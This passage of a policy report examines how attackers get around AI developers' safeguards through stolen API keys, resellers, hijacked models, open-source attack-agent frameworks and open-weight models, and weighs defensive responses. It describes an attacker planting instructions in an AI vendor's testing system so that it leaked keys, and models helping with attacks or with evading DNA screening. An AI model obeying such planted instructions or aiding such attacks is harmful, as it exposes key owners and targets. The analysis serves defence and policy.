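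On balance, blocking with fast verification favours defenders as long as the restricted models are clearly better than what attackers can get elsewhere. Without fast verification, blocking would probably do more harm than good in ordinary security work, because honest users far outnumber criminals and would lose the same help. The defenders' advantage shrinks as open-weight models catch up, so a developer should loosen restrictions on abilities that have become freely available.

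Defenders also need to act quickly. A company that discovers an intruder on a Saturday may need an agent to analyse the malware that day, and a two-day review would be too slow for an attack that takes three hours. Developers could reduce this delay by verifying security teams before they need help and by keeping staff available to handle emergency applications.

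## Stolen access, resellers and open-weight models

Identity checks, blocks and bans work best on operators who use the developer's service through their own accounts. An operator can avoid these controls by stealing a customer's access, buying access from an unauthorised reseller, or running an open-weight model themselves. With stolen access, the operator's requests appear under the customer's name. A reseller mixes them with other people's requests. If the operator runs the model themselves, the developer doesn't see the requests at all.

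### Stolen keys and accounts

A customer's software sends an access key, which works like a long password, with each request so that the AI company knows whom to bill. Anthropic says a thief can sell a stolen key to other criminals, use it to get computing power for an attack at the victim's expense, and hide their identity, because the activity appears under the victim's name.

The criminal GTG-50020 broke into hotel-booking and financial companies, and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one company's data, before turning to the AI industry. GTG-50020 planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system that made it output the vendor's keys to several companies' models. The attacks switched automatically to those keys and continued against the vendor and unrelated targets. GTG-50029, the French-speaking activist, rotated among stolen keys so that the attacks blended in with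 the owners' normal traffic.

Google considers the cost of the best models and of computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Free access lowers that barrier. In the earlier break-even example, a $500 attempt was profitable only against targets worth more than $25,000. If $400 of that was model fees and a victim of stolen access paid them instead, the break-even point would fall to $5,000.

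Mandiant handled several of these thefts in 2026, and Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that victims have faced charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total.

The developer's classifiers still check every request made with a stolen key, but Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy* (2026) explains that the provider treats the requests as the customer's ordinary use. A sudden jump in volume suggests theft, as does activity in a service the customer never used. In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruders turned on AI services that had been off. Theft is harder to notice when the thief keeps usage low. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts, and an attacker's requests could pass for normal growth if they added 5% to a busy customer's traffic.

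The developer can cancel the key and warn the customer, but cancelling it may also shut down the customer's own products, so false alarms are harmful. A key from a customer with trusted access would be especially useful to a thief, who might also get the relaxed safeguards.

### The resale trade

Many thieves resell the access. Google found one group breaking into companies while another ran an "LLM Mixer", a service that pools stolen access and sells it to subscribers. One such service, Jet Night, sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. According to Help Net Security, someone supplying it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that bill, which supports Google's view that it can make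 a profit only with stolen keys.

LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, describes discounts of up to 97% and sellers who promise a free replacement if the developer bans an account. Not all pooled accounts are stolen. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked group that used a type of relay software that combines several Claude, Gemini and OpenAI accounts. Another group tried to automate opening and cancelling premium accounts.

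Some resellers also cheat their customers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. A criminal who buys from such a reseller may therefore get a weaker model and reveal the planned attack to other criminals.

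If a reseller supplies the real model, the developer still receives the text of each request. But one account may send requests from dozens of unrelated people, and the reseller's relay spreads a single operator's workflow across many accounts. This makes an account's history much less useful for detecting misuse. Checks on individual requests are less affected, particularly when the agent's scaffold resends the earlier steps each time.

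Google recommends that developers look for the network traces of relay services. A developer could also buy access from a reseller, see which accounts carry its test requests, and shut those accounts down. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys. But a reseller can buy more keys or switch to another company's model. The platform in the chikungunya case switched models for requests that Claude would refuse.

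### An agent designed to run on hijacked models

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec used a honeypot, a fake AI service meant to attract attackers, to capture an attack agent's instructions. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the agent's makers designed it to run on other people's models and take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It had about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet, stealing databases and spreading software that mines cryptocurrency.

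The honeypot did not run any of these tools. Symantec's report, published on 21 October, is therefore good evidence of what the makers intended the agent to do, but not of whether it could do it. Symantec considered none of the techniques new, but warned that combining them in one agent lowers the skill an attacker needs.

An operator who hijacks a model avoids both the cost and the risk of a ban, but sends evidence of the misuse to the model's owner. Sysdig, another security company, captured the complete design of an attack tool because the tool sent its full instructions to the model with every request. The owner of a hijacked model could do the same, but only if they were recording the traffic and knew what to look for.

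### Public attack frameworks

GTG-1002 developed its own attack framework, but attackers can now download one. PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI are open-source frameworks for testing a network's security that users can connect to different models. If a model's developer bans an account, the operator loses access to that model but keeps the framework and can connect it to another model.

These frameworks are spreading quickly. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026) reports that an attacker used an adapted version of PentAGI to scan many organisations in Asia between late August and early October 2026. OKDiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky found CyberStrikeAI in attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America.

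The security company TrendAI examined an exposed server from another CyberStrikeAI campaign, which took place in October. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports its findings. The framework divided the work among 44 agents, tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format. This shows a high degree of automation, but it does not mean that the attacker broke into all 19. The models the agents used are unknown.

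Opinions differ on how much skill a framework replaces. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the FBI says that ARTEX, a similar framework, lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets. TrendAI, which is more restrained, found two other campaigns against Japanese targets in which people led the work and used AI mainly to plan or to write tools. It concludes that attackers are still "looking for unlocked doors", but can now try thousands at once. A beginner with a framework is therefore most dangerous to organisations that have neglected basic security.

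When many attackers use the same scaffold, they leave similar traces. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google has deployed rules for detecting ARTEX and that Mandiant has published a guide to strengthening networks against AI-powered attacks. These measures can work whichever model the attacker uses, although attackers who modify the scaffold will be harder to recognise.

### How far open-weight models trail

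The developer of an open-weight model has to act against misuse before publication, by testing the model, training it to refuse harmful requests or deciding not to release it. After publication, the developer cannot withdraw the copies that people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

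AISI estimates that the 80% time horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in four months and 2.8 in seven, so with this lag of four to seven months, the best closed models could complete tasks about two to three times as long as the best open-weight ones could. With the older lag, the factor would have been 2.4 to 4.4.

The difference may be larger on the hardest work. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but much worse than the leading American models. Kimi K3 also helped with the attacks without refusing.

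The lag between the best models and open-weight models gives defenders time to use the best models to find and fix flaws before anyone can run an equally capable model unobserved. GPT-6 Astra, which later took over AISI's Zero Energy network, came out in September 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model with similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. The Decoder reports that AISI warns the narrower gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. An organisation that updates its systems only twice a year could fail to install fixes before such a model appears.

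Running a large model also takes expensive hardware, and some attackers steal access to it. LB.ua reports that criminals and state-linked groups, including a Chinese espionage group, have installed their own models on companies' hacked cloud servers. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026) describes an intruder who built an AI system inside a victim's cloud account and asked the provider to let the account use more graphics processors.

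### What others can do

When the developer cannot see or stop the operator, other organisations may still be able to.

| Who can act | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' customers | Protect keys, cap spending and watch for unexpected use | Thieves can use an exposed key within minutes |
| Cloud companies and model hosts | Check who rents large amounts of computing power, and monitor the models they run for others | They cannot see an operator's own machines |
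| Software makers | Fix flaws faster and install updates automatically | An update can reveal the flaw it fixes |
| DNA synthesis firms | Screen orders for dangerous sequences and check customers | A buyer may find a firm that does not screen |
| Police | Arrest operators and resellers, and seize their servers | Suspects may live in countries that will not cooperate |

Customers are in the best position to prevent theft. OKDiario mentions a Microsoft finding that AI agents search public code for exposed keys, and that data can be stolen as little as five minutes after a key is exposed. Replacing keys every week is too slow to prevent this, so companies need to keep keys out of public code. If a key is exposed anyway, a spending cap limits the bill. With a cap of $1,000 a day, a thief cannot run up a $100,000 bill overnight. John Hultquist of Google Threat Intelligence Group argues in World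 Journal's *Google威脅情報小組警示：LLM劫持正興起* that these precautions also protect other organisations from large numbers of cheap autonomous attacks. But most of that benefit goes to strangers, so companies may spend less on security than would be best for everyone.

Cloud companies can check the identity of customers who want a lot of computing power and confirm unusual requests with the account's owner. A phone call to the victim might have exposed the intruder who wanted more graphics processors. A company that runs open-weight models for its customers can also monitor requests, much as the developer of a closed model does. Strict checks would burden small firms and researchers, so it makes sense to reserve them for very large or suspicious orders.

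Faster updates protect against all attackers who rely on known flaws, whatever model they use. But software makers need to get the updates installed as well as publish them. The PaperCut campaign began four days after the flaws became public. Automatic installation shortens the time that systems are exposed, but a faulty update can disrupt a hospital or factory, so some customers will want to test it first.

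DNA screening works in a similar way, because the firm examines the order and the buyer rather than the AI conversation behind them. It can therefore stop someone who planned the work on a private model, but not a laboratory that already has the material or can make its own DNA. Firms also need to expect attempts to evade their checks, since an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its external classifiers helped with such evasion.

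Police have good reason to focus on resellers, because closing one service can cut off many attackers at once. Resellers also have to advertise and take payments, which gives investigators evidence to follow. Customers can move to a competitor, so closures will have a lasting effect only if they are frequent enough to make the business risky.

### Whether safeguards only displace misuse

Sceptics of developers' safeguards can point to operators who switched to another model. The attackers in the Mexican government breach turned to ChatGPT, and the Chinese user connected a self-hosted model to the radar-jamming software. Few determined attackers will have to do without AI altogether while stolen keys, replacement accounts and open-weight models are available.

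Blocking attackers from the best model can make their attacks less likely to succeed, even if they all keep trying. Suppose 100 attackers each have a 10% chance of success with the best model and a 5% chance with an open-weight one. If the developer blocks them all, and 20 get back in with stolen access while the other 80 use the open-weight model, the expected number of successes falls from ten to six. If the open-weight model improved enough to give a 9% chance, the expected number would fall only to 9.2.

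Several findings suggest that attackers lose some capability when they are displaced. Kimi K3 trailed the best American models on offensive cyber tasks and trailed Opus 5 in Anthropic's drone tests. Stolen access may not include the strongest models. For example, GTG-50020 never reached the unreleased Claude model. Anthropic reports that only one of its misuse cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. That record covers only the misuse Anthropic found, but it fits what we would expect if restrictions on the strongest models were working.

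Prices are harder to interpret. Infor.pl reports that average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026. Bans may have made accounts scarcer, but better agents would also have increased demand. Some resellers still offer discounts of up to 97%, so many buyers may be trying to save money rather than get around safeguards.

When safeguards push attackers to other models, how much capability they lose depends on the task. For attacks on neglected systems with known flaws, a free framework and an open-weight model may be nearly as good as the best closed model, so a developer's safeguards will prevent little of this crime. Safeguards matter more when the attacker needs to find new flaws, break into a well-defended network or do advanced biological research, because a few months' difference in capability could decide whether the project succeeds.
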